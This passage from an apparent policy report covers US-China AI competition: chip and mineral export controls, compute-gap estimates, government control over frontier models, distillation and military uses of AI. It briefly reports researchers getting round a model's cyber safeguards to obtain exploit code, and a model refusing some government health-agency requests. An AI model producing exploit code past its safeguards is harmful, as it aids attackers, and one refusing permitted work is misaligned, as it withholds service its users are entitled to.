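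**Chip design.** Since January 2025, chip factories have had to presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better is a restricted AI chip. A factory could overcome this presumption if the designer had American approval, or if the factory or an approved packaging company verified that the finished chip had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion. The South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (전자신문) explains that the transistor check no longer suffices if the designer or its parent company is based in China, the five added countries or certain others. Those designers now need American approval. The aim is to stop Chinese-funded front companies from ordering AI chips in pieces that each fall below the limit. The risk was evident in 2024, when TSMC found that chips it had made for a little-known Chinese designer, Sophgo, matched parts of an AI processor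 from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips.

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied to most of the world. The new approach covers only countries and customers that Washington distrusts. It depends heavily on data-centre operators finding out who owns their customers, and a supplier that is deceived may lack the "knowledge" that triggers the remote-access licence. There is also reason to doubt enforcement, because BIS took 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

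### China's mineral controls

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but difficult and dirty to separate. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. It also produces almost all of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics.

China began to license exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington announced export controls on high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports fell by about three quarters within two months, and Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets.

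This threat to car factories led Washington to loosen its controls on chip technology. When it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 AI chip to China in July 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the decision was part of the agreement on magnets. Washington also lifted a brief ban on selling chip-design software to China.

In October 2025 China went further and copied the American method of claiming authority over goods made abroad. Its rules covered goods in which Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and singled out advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for special review. They came after the United States extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, each government agreed to suspend its new measure for a year, but China kept the licensing requirements it had introduced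 in April.

China can also use its mineral controls against America's allies. In January 2026, during a dispute over remarks by Japan's prime minister about Taiwan, China banned exports to Japan of civilian goods with military uses if they could strengthen Japan's armed forces. Japanese manufacturers worried about their supplies of rare earths. The controls may also explain Washington's caution in November. Trump defended Lutnick's delay in blacklisting Megaspeed by saying that he had been careful not to upset China.

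Withholding rare earths costs China little. American imports of rare-earth metals and compounds were worth only about $170 million in 2024, while Nvidia alone wrote off $4.5 billion in H20 stock and orders after the April 2025 ban. But other countries can build refineries with known technology, which is much easier than reproducing ASML's machines. After China interrupted shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90 to 60 percent, though this took more than a decade. The main obstacle is that China can lower its prices and bankrupt new competitors. The US Defense Department therefore guaranteed the American producer MP Materials a minimum price in July 2025.

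### The size of the compute gap

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) compares two American policies. In the transactional scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress close off remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has one version in which China succeeds in expanding its own chip production and one in which it doesn't. Rhodium divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

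| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip output | 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement raises the gap between American and Chinese compute in 2027 from 6 times to 12. If American compute is the same in both scenarios, about half of the compute Chinese companies would otherwise have that year comes from rented, smuggled or newly licensed chips. Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the illegal routes, which it has not managed so far. Rhodium considers a muddled policy between the two more likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

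Other data support a current gap of roughly this size. In Segal's figures for May 2025, the United States has 75 percent of computing cluster performance and China has 15 percent, a fivefold gap. These figures cover only publicly known clusters and assign them by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count as Chinese.

Comparisons of chip production show a far larger gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the generous assumption that Huawei produces 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, it estimates Huawei's output of computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The 2027 estimate implies that Nvidia's output roughly quadruples between 2026 and 2027. If it grew 2.5 times instead, Huawei's share would be about 3 percent, which hardly changes the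 conclusion. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites an even lower estimate for 2026, in which Huawei produces the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 6.89 million on the American side. Both publications argue for strict controls.

On these estimates, American production is 25 to 110 times Huawei's, while Rhodium puts the gap in available compute at only six- or sevenfold. This is partly because American companies sell chips worldwide and China has other chipmakers. But much of the difference must come from American chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented. China's supply of compute is therefore more exposed to American policy than the gap in available compute suggests.

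H200 sales could have the largest effect on China's computing power. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that sales up to the legal maximum would raise China's total processing power in 2026 to more than 3.5 times its expected level. With 280,000 H200s, the Chinese developer DeepSeek would match xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as it stood in March. Rhodium estimates a smaller effect, with Chinese compute halving if all three routes close. Its estimate is more plausible as a forecast, because officials in both Washington and Beijing would have to allow sales near the legal maximum.

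A large gap in compute doesn't imply an equally large gap in ability. If American compute doubles every nine months and Chinese compute follows the same path, a sevenfold gap is equivalent to a delay of about 25 months, and widening the gap from sixfold to twelvefold adds nine months. Yet Chinese models trailed American ones by only seven months on average from 2023 to 2025. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, and a company can put most of its chips into one important training run. China's chip shortage may matter more when millions of people and AI agents want to use the finished model at once.

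### Do controls preserve the lead or hasten self-reliance?

Supporters of controls argue that compute is the one input China can't quickly replace. Feith points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called the shortage of advanced chips a major constraint. Critics reply that the shortage gives China a reason to end its dependence. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls bought time but argues that they also encouraged an independent Chinese industry. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. But China could meet that target largely with older kinds of chips and still lack the best ones.

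Rhodium's scenarios can be used to test the critics' argument, although Rhodium doesn't use them this way. Under the transactional policy, China would have 20 percent as much compute as the United States in 2030 if its own chip output is weak, and 33 percent if it is strong. Under strict controls, it would have 6 or 20 percent. If the critics are completely right, strict controls cause strong Chinese output and a deal would have kept it weak, so China has 20 percent either way. In every other combination, China has less under strict controls. The controls would backfire by 2030 only if Chinese factories did better than in Rhodium's optimistic case.

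The two outcomes at 20 percent would give Washington different amounts of leverage. If China could have roughly 6 percent without new American supplies, then under the transactional policy the other 14 points would come from chips that American companies sold or rented out. Under strict controls, Washington would have no control over any of the 20 percent. Jensen Huang and others who oppose tighter controls argue that a dependent China is easier to influence than a self-sufficient one.

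The case for leverage is much stronger for renting compute than for selling chips. An American cloud company can see how much compute a customer uses and can end the service in an afternoon. Once Nvidia has delivered an H200 to China, Washington can't monitor its use or take it back. But even a rental policy works only if Chinese companies become dependent enough for a cut-off to hurt, and Beijing has strong reason to prevent that. It could let its companies rent American chips while it pays for domestic ones, which would lead to a threefold gap, the smallest in Rhodium's table.

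It is hard to tell how much the controls have contributed to China's chip effort, because the effort began before them. China's first national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, the second about 204 billion in 2019, and the third 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in May 2024. The second fund, raised before the October 2022 controls, was almost 50 percent larger than the first, and the third, raised after them, was about 70 percent larger than the second. This fits the view that the controls sped up a policy China would have pursued anyway.

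The chip controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers mainly by giving them customers. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei chips when they could buy better ones from Nvidia. Now they place large orders, and Huawei and SMIC learn from filling them. Controls on chipmaking equipment have less of this drawback. Chinese toolmakers gain customers too, but a chip factory can't replace a missing lithography machine with a domestic one that doesn't exist yet. Rhodium finds that under strict controls, China's own output becomes the dominant variable by 2030, so restrictions on equipment may matter more in the long run than restrictions on chips. Equipment restrictions also depend more on other governments, above all the Dutch and the Japanese.

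Another cost is lost sales, which leave American companies with less money for research. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* reports the concern that broad restrictions weaken American firms without clear gains in security. For AI chips, this cost is small as long as demand exceeds supply, because Nvidia can sell other buyers most of what it doesn't sell to China. The cost would grow if the building boom ended.

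Repeated policy changes weaken the case for controls without satisfying the critics. The newsletter AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from each reversal that Washington could cut off American chips at any time. China therefore keeps investing in its own industry even when Washington loosens the rules, and its AI companies use the American chips they can get in the meantime.

Strict controls would probably preserve a larger American lead in compute until about 2030, but there is little evidence about the years after that. If China eventually builds a complete chip industry, the United States will lose both the lead and the leverage. Whether delaying China is worth that risk depends largely on whether a few years' lead could bring a lasting advantage, as it might if AI systems come to do most AI research.

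## Who controls the models: companies, governments and foreign users

Chip controls hold back companies that want to build AI. A government can also pressure countries that only use AI, by cutting off their access to finished models. But the US government doesn't own the models it would have to withhold.

### Private ownership

Private companies own the most capable AI models, whereas the US government paid for the first atomic bombs, owned the plants that made them and, from 1946, treated nearly all knowledge of their design as secret by law. According to Segal's figures, the government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025, about 3 percent of the more than $109 billion that American private investors put into AI in 2024. Including military research would raise that share, but it would still be small.

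The developer decides when to train a model, how to test it and who may use it, so officials often learn what a model can do from the company. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview from general release. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the model could find more than ten thousand flaws in networks whose owners believed they were highly secure. Anthropic briefed senior US officials, then let selected organisations use the model to repair their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing.

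At first only American organisations could take part. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain about this. Anthropic eventually gave access to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), but the European Union waited about two months longer than the first American users. Anthropic, a private company, had in effect decided which countries could repair their networks first.

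### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

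The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is correct, the Amazon technique gave foreigners nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

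The government didn't publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never one that applied to all foreigners everywhere. President Trump had signed an executive order ruling out mandatory licensing of AI models ten days before the government issued this one.

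On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its strongest models, to warn them quickly of serious ways round its safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests.

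Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, than with foreign users. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests instead that officials wanted to stop Fable's release to everyone and used export law because it was available. The outcome fits this explanation best, since Washington gained more influence over testing and then let foreigners use Fable again. Hostility to Anthropic can't be the only reason, because officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

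### What a cut-off is worth

The shutdown alarmed allied politicians. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option".

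The immediate harm was probably small, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good and remained available. Suppose a French bank saves €10 million a year with Fable and would save €9 million with the closest American alternative. Losing Fable would cost the bank €1 million a year, or about €50,000 over 18 days, plus the cost of switching. If the US government cut off every American model, and the best model the bank could download instead saved it only €6 million, the loss would be €4 million a year. The US government has much more leverage than any single AI company because it can order all of them to cut off access at once.

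This leverage will grow as foreign governments and companies rely more on AI. AI Frontiers points out that European public services and critical infrastructure don't yet depend heavily on American models. To use access as a threat against one country, Washington would also need AI companies to know where their customers come from, which Anthropic didn't know in June. The June order proved that Washington could cut allies off, but it wasn't an attempt to make them do anything, since it came with no demand that a foreign government could meet to regain access.

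A long cut-off would also have hurt the United States. Foreign researchers do much of the work in American AI companies, so barring them from the newest models would have slowed the development of the next ones.

The damage to America's reputation is harder to measure. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the order to Edward Snowden's disclosures that year about American surveillance of foreigners' internet traffic. Foreign customers then looked for other suppliers, and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Yet distrust has so far led to new rules more than to lost customers. The EU still gets 70 percent of its cloud computing from abroad, according to official figures that Nolan cites.

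Customers can switch AI models more easily than cloud systems, so they may react more strongly this time. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects, but many of these plans predate the order. A cheaper precaution is to keep a second model ready. In Axios's *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese open models would be an attractive backup for some uses. He added that no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make Washington reconsider.

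### Chinese open-weight models

Once a company has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't switch it off or see the prompts. The threat of being cut off from the best American models is therefore only as strong as their lead over the best downloadable model. In October 2026 that lead was 26 points on the Artificial Analysis index, which matters for difficult research or cyberdefence but much less for sorting invoices.

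American companies use Chinese open models too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large firms were adopting them because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. According to the news site The Record, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing more American open models.

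The warning that a Chinese model would be hard to remove is most convincing for a company that has retrained the model on its own data and built products around it. A company that only sends standard requests to a model could probably replace it in weeks. The security risk also depends on how a company uses the model. If the company sends data to a service in China, the Chinese authorities may be able to obtain the data or have the service shut down. Running a copy on the company's own servers avoids both dangers, but the model may still have hidden flaws that are hard to find, because engineers can't predict from the weights how it will respond to every input.

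China gains some influence from supplying these models, but little power to coerce. It can't take back copies that users abroad have already downloaded, but it could tell its companies to stop publishing new models. Users who relied on free upgrades would then have to pay for another model or fall behind. Free models also take customers from American companies and encourage engineers abroad to build their tools around Chinese designs.

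The models can also spread Chinese political views. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Users who have the weights can train much of this out, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 model, but many won't.

### Distillation

Even when a company keeps its model's weights secret, competitors can use the model's answers to train their own. In this process, called distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to produce outputs similar to those of a strong "teacher" model. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible next word. A customer usually sees only the finished text, and so trains the student to make that text more likely. Answers that include the reasoning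 are especially useful because the student can learn the method as well as the result.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 suggests that distillation helps a follower catch up more than take the lead. Its researchers tested two ways of improving a model with 32 billion parameters. Practising on automatically marked problems brought the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition for school students to 47 percent, while distillation, which trained it on R1's answers, brought the score to 72.6 percent. The researchers noted that distillation was also cheaper, but that advancing beyond the best existing models would probably still require stronger base models and more large-scale practice.

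In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so such accounts are hard to detect one by one. It is unclear how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models, because their developers also do strong research. But distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is one plausible reason why Chinese models trail American ones by only months even though China's supply of compute is years behind.

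American companies can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning and checking customers' identities. Limiting a model to a few vetted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, works better because competitors have fewer chances to copy it, but the company loses most of the income it could earn by selling the model widely.

### The Pentagon dispute

Before the June order tested Washington's power to stop a company from supplying its models, a dispute with Anthropic had raised the question of whether the government could make a company supply them on the government's terms. American military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead.

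Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't address the new kinds of surveillance AI made possible. Other developers accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both dangerous and essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing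 any business with it.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't change or shut down a Claude model that runs on Pentagon systems, or see the prompts. Its two restrictions on the model's use existed only in the contract. But a developer can influence a model's behavior through training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and political judgments into a future model.

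The courts have reached different conclusions. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that a Pentagon official wrote to Amodei one day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted the concern that an overly restricted model might stop working during a military operation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

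The government punished Anthropic but couldn't make it accept the new terms. The punishment didn't cripple the company, whose annualised revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, although a court order suspended the harshest measures from 26 March. But in June, Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department within hours. A government can enforce a ban with a single letter, but it needs developers' cooperation to get a model trained for a purpose they oppose.

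In this case the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, but a refusal would matter much more if only one company had a good enough model. Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's help. Goldstein cites reports in June that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations.

Chinese companies have much less room to refuse their government's demands. Segal writes that their interests sometimes differ from the state's but the Communist Party is clearly in command, and he considers the resulting stability an advantage. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. But companies that fear punishment may hide bad news, so tighter control doesn't guarantee that officials know what a model can do.

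### Are AI companies powers in their own right?

The political analyst Ian Bremmer, whom Segal quotes, argues that technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. Segal warns that these companies could cut off weaker states in disputes over taxes or regulation. Meta did something similar in 2023, when it removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada because a new law would have made it pay publishers. An AI company could do more damage by cutting off a country whose hospitals and banks relied on its model.

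AI companies also help write the rules for their own industry. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is, partly because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. This spending suggests that the companies have political influence, but also that they have much to fear from legislators.

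The home government has the advantage in an open conflict with an AI company. The company's data centres are on territory the state controls, its chips are subject to export law, and the company can't use force. Moving abroad wouldn't free an American company from this pressure, because US export rules would still apply to its chips.

Governments have the least control over AI models when they depend on companies for information about them. In June officials acted on a finding by Amazon's researchers, then spent more than two weeks reviewing the evidence with Anthropic. Officials can't restrict a model they don't know about, so the early access that Anthropic has promised should help, although a promise binds the company less than a law would.

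Foreign governments have to deal with both the company that supplies a model and Washington. A contract with Anthropic can guarantee access only as long as the Commerce Department allows it. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that Europe build data centres that American companies need. Anthropic, for example, is so short of computing capacity that in May it agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for more.

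## How AI changes military strength

AI can strengthen a country's armed forces by enlarging the economy that pays for them, improving weapons and decisions, and helping the whole force adapt faster than its enemies. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) divide the subject similarly in *AI and International Security*, after interviewing senior national security officials on OpenAI's behalf.

Economic growth from AI strengthens armed forces slowly. If AI raises American output by 5.4 percent over ten years, as in the IMF working paper's high case, a $30 trillion economy would produce an extra $1.6 trillion a year. Armed forces that receive 3 percent of output would get about $49 billion of the increase, enough for three or four large aircraft carriers a year.

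Better weapons can change a battle quickly, but the enemy can copy them or find a way around them. In a long war, how quickly a force adapts may matter more than any one weapon. Suppose each new type of drone works for three months before the enemy learns to jam it. A force that then takes two months to field a replacement has a working drone 60 percent of the time (three months in every five), while a force that takes two years has one only 11 percent of the time.

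### Money and organisation

Armed forces often own a new technology for years before they learn to use it well. In his adoption-capacity theory, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much it costs to adopt and how far a force has to reorganise. Adoption usually costs less if civilian companies already make the technology. Reorganising is hardest when an innovation changes what a force sees as its main job or threatens the status of its leading officers.

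| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Spreads quickly and gives nobody a lasting lead | Favours young or small forces that are willing to change |
| Expensive | Favours states that are already rich | Spreads slowly, so the few that succeed keep a long lead |

Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganise extensively. Britain's Royal Navy invented them in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

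*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI. Horowitz considers AI a general-purpose technology, so what a military needs to adopt it depends on the use. Project Maven, the Pentagon's project to sort through drone video automatically, required little reorganisation because it didn't threaten any powerful group of officers. Swarms of cheap drones would require much more, since they could replace the crewed aircraft on which air force careers depend. Horowitz cites the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers autonomously, as a case where bureaucratic resistance kept a disruptive weapon out of production.

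Horowitz described two ways military AI might spread. If it stays close to commercial AI, many countries will obtain it quickly and the pioneers will gain little. If the best military uses come from secret defence research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, the pioneers could keep a lead. Both have partly happened. Frontier models come almost entirely from the United States and China, but any army can download an open-weight model and run it with a small fraction of the computing power used to train it.

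Rich countries with small populations have a particular reason to adopt military AI, because they have few recruits. Horowitz names Australia, Canada and Israel among them. He also expects autocrats to welcome machines that reduce their dependence on soldiers they don't trust.

His article predates general-purpose language models and considers systems that each do one narrow task. General models may make reorganising a little easier, because officers can instruct them in plain language, but they don't reduce resistance from people whose roles would shrink, such as fighter pilots.

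### Electricity as a precedent

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply Ding's economic theory of diffusion to armed forces. They argue that a general-purpose technology affects military strength through many uses, some of them mundane, and by making the factories that supply the army more productive. They expect the largest effects to take decades.

The military uses of electricity were hard to predict. Around 1900, many people expected it to produce a war-winning weapon, such as a ray that could destroy whole armies. Militaries instead used it for searchlights, radio and systems for aiming a ship's guns together. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who patented many electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Within about ten years, ships could hardly operate without it.

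| Use | Enabling discovery | First military use | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1888 | 1900 | 1914 |
| Radio in the German air force | 1888 | 1916–18 (air forces generally) | 1938 |
| Electric rapid-fire guns in the US Army | 1886 | 1950s | 1960s |

The delays came partly from people. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio because senior officers at sea did not want officials on land to be able to give them orders. The armed forces also had to train electricians, many of whom then left for better-paid civilian jobs.

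Electricity may have mattered even more in factories than on ships. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, which made mass production much easier. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. Much higher wartime spending on aircraft also contributed to that increase.

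Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. They contrast Britain with Russia. In 1904 Russia jammed Japanese radio, the first use of electronic warfare in combat, but its electrical industry was too weak to build on this. Russia didn't reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. To check that Russia wasn't slow with all new technology, they compare electricity with submarines, a narrower invention that all the leading navies had in substantial numbers by 1913.

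Horowitz suggests that commercial technology tends to narrow military gaps. One counterargument is that an army can download a model without reorganising its supply depots, repair shops and intelligence staff around AI, just as an army could buy a dynamo without electrifying. This argument is persuasive for uses that reach into every part of a force. It is weaker for a single cheap weapon, such as an explosive drone, which even a poor army can learn to use in months.

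AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because an engineer can send new software to thousands of drones overnight, while a navy had to rewire its ships one at a time. But testing, training and purchasing still take time. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study to identify eight bottlenecks that keep the Pentagon from transforming as quickly as it wants.

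Ding and Dafoe's theory implies that the United States currently has the advantage, because it has the strongest AI industry. A military also needs good ties to that industry, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over "all lawful uses" damaged one of them. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) appears to have drawn a similar lesson about the value of adopting AI broadly. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) finds that the PLA treats integrating AI throughout the force as the key to "intelligentization", its word for modernising with AI.

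### Four competitions in future warfare

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines how AI would affect four contests that recur in most wars: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The researchers chose this approach because lists of AI weapons go out of date quickly. They call the report a preliminary assessment and note that research on how AI changes fighting is still at an early stage.

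The researchers covered in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* expect AI to favour quantity. In their main example, 300 excellent jets fight 950 simpler drones. They use Lanchester's square law, a First World War model of attrition. When every aircraft can fire at every enemy aircraft, a force's strength is q × n², where n is the number of aircraft and q is how fast each one destroys enemies. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and takes longer to destroy. If each jet is nine times as deadly as a drone, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

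The nine-to-one advantage comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that edge over the American P-51 propeller fighter. The researchers think it is probably about the largest advantage one side can have over an advanced opponent. AI lowers the price of a fighter, because an aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat, life support or years of flight training, and its owner can keep it in storage like a missile. By their estimate, China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. At that ratio the 950 drones cost as much as about 200 jets, so the winning side also spends a third less.

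The result depends heavily on the square law. If only a few aircraft can reach the fight at a time, strength rises in proportion to numbers rather than to their square, and the jets win by 2,700 to 950. Long distances could have this effect over the Pacific, because small, cheap aircraft usually can't fly far. Where quantity does win, the country that can manufacture the most aircraft has the advantage. That should worry American planners, since China makes most of the world's small civilian drones.

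Many analysts expect AI to make hiding harder, because it can search satellite images, radar data and radio traffic much faster than people can. The RAND researchers think AI could instead make hiding easier. They propose AI systems that plan deception, which a 2019 article in War on the Rocks called "fog of war machines". Such a system could direct decoys, generate false radio messages and schedule troop movements for when no satellite is overhead.

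One argument that AI will struggle to find hidden forces is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is always both fast and exact. For example, if three satellite images each show ten similar trucks, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the trucks across the images. But approximate methods often solve such problems well enough, which weakens the argument. Much also depends on how good the decoys are. Suppose an army hides 20 missile launchers among 180 decoys. An attacker who can't tell them apart needs 200 missiles to hit every launcher. With AI that classifies 90 percent of the objects correctly, the attacker would need only 36 missiles to hit 18 of the launchers. Better decoys would raise the number of missiles needed. The same contest between hiding and finding affects nuclear deterrence, which depends on keeping some missiles hidden.

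The RAND researchers expect less change in command. They predict that mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local commanders decide how to reach them, will survive rather than give way to a single artificial general at headquarters or to swarms that make all their own decisions. Headquarters and units at the front each know things that the other doesn't, and better software at both ends leaves that difference in place. Better communications could reduce it, but enemies try to jam them. Sorin Adam Matei and Kyle Parris Reed argue in Parameters (2025), a US Army War College journal, that AI can support mission command by condensing the data that many units send from the field.

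This could favour the United States, whose armed forces already teach mission command, which gives junior officers more freedom to make decisions. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future Conflict* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese military writers recognise that future war will demand more of human decision-makers. But giving junior officers more freedom is politically awkward in the PLA, where commanders share authority with Communist Party commissars. Every state has reasons to limit delegation for some decisions, above all the launch of nuclear weapons.

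In cyber conflict, attackers have the advantage today because they need to find only one flaw among millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect every line. The RAND researchers think AI could eventually favour defence by helping programmers write code with far fewer flaws. This prediction is the most conditional of the four, because companies would have to replace a great deal of old software, and an enemy who took over a defender's AI security system could gain access to the whole network.

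The researchers recommend that the US military use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Much of this would be a change for the Pentagon, which has long preferred a small number of excellent weapons. They suggest that the side that reorganises best may gain more than the side with the best algorithm, which is close to what Horowitz's theory predicts.

### Targeting in the war on Iran

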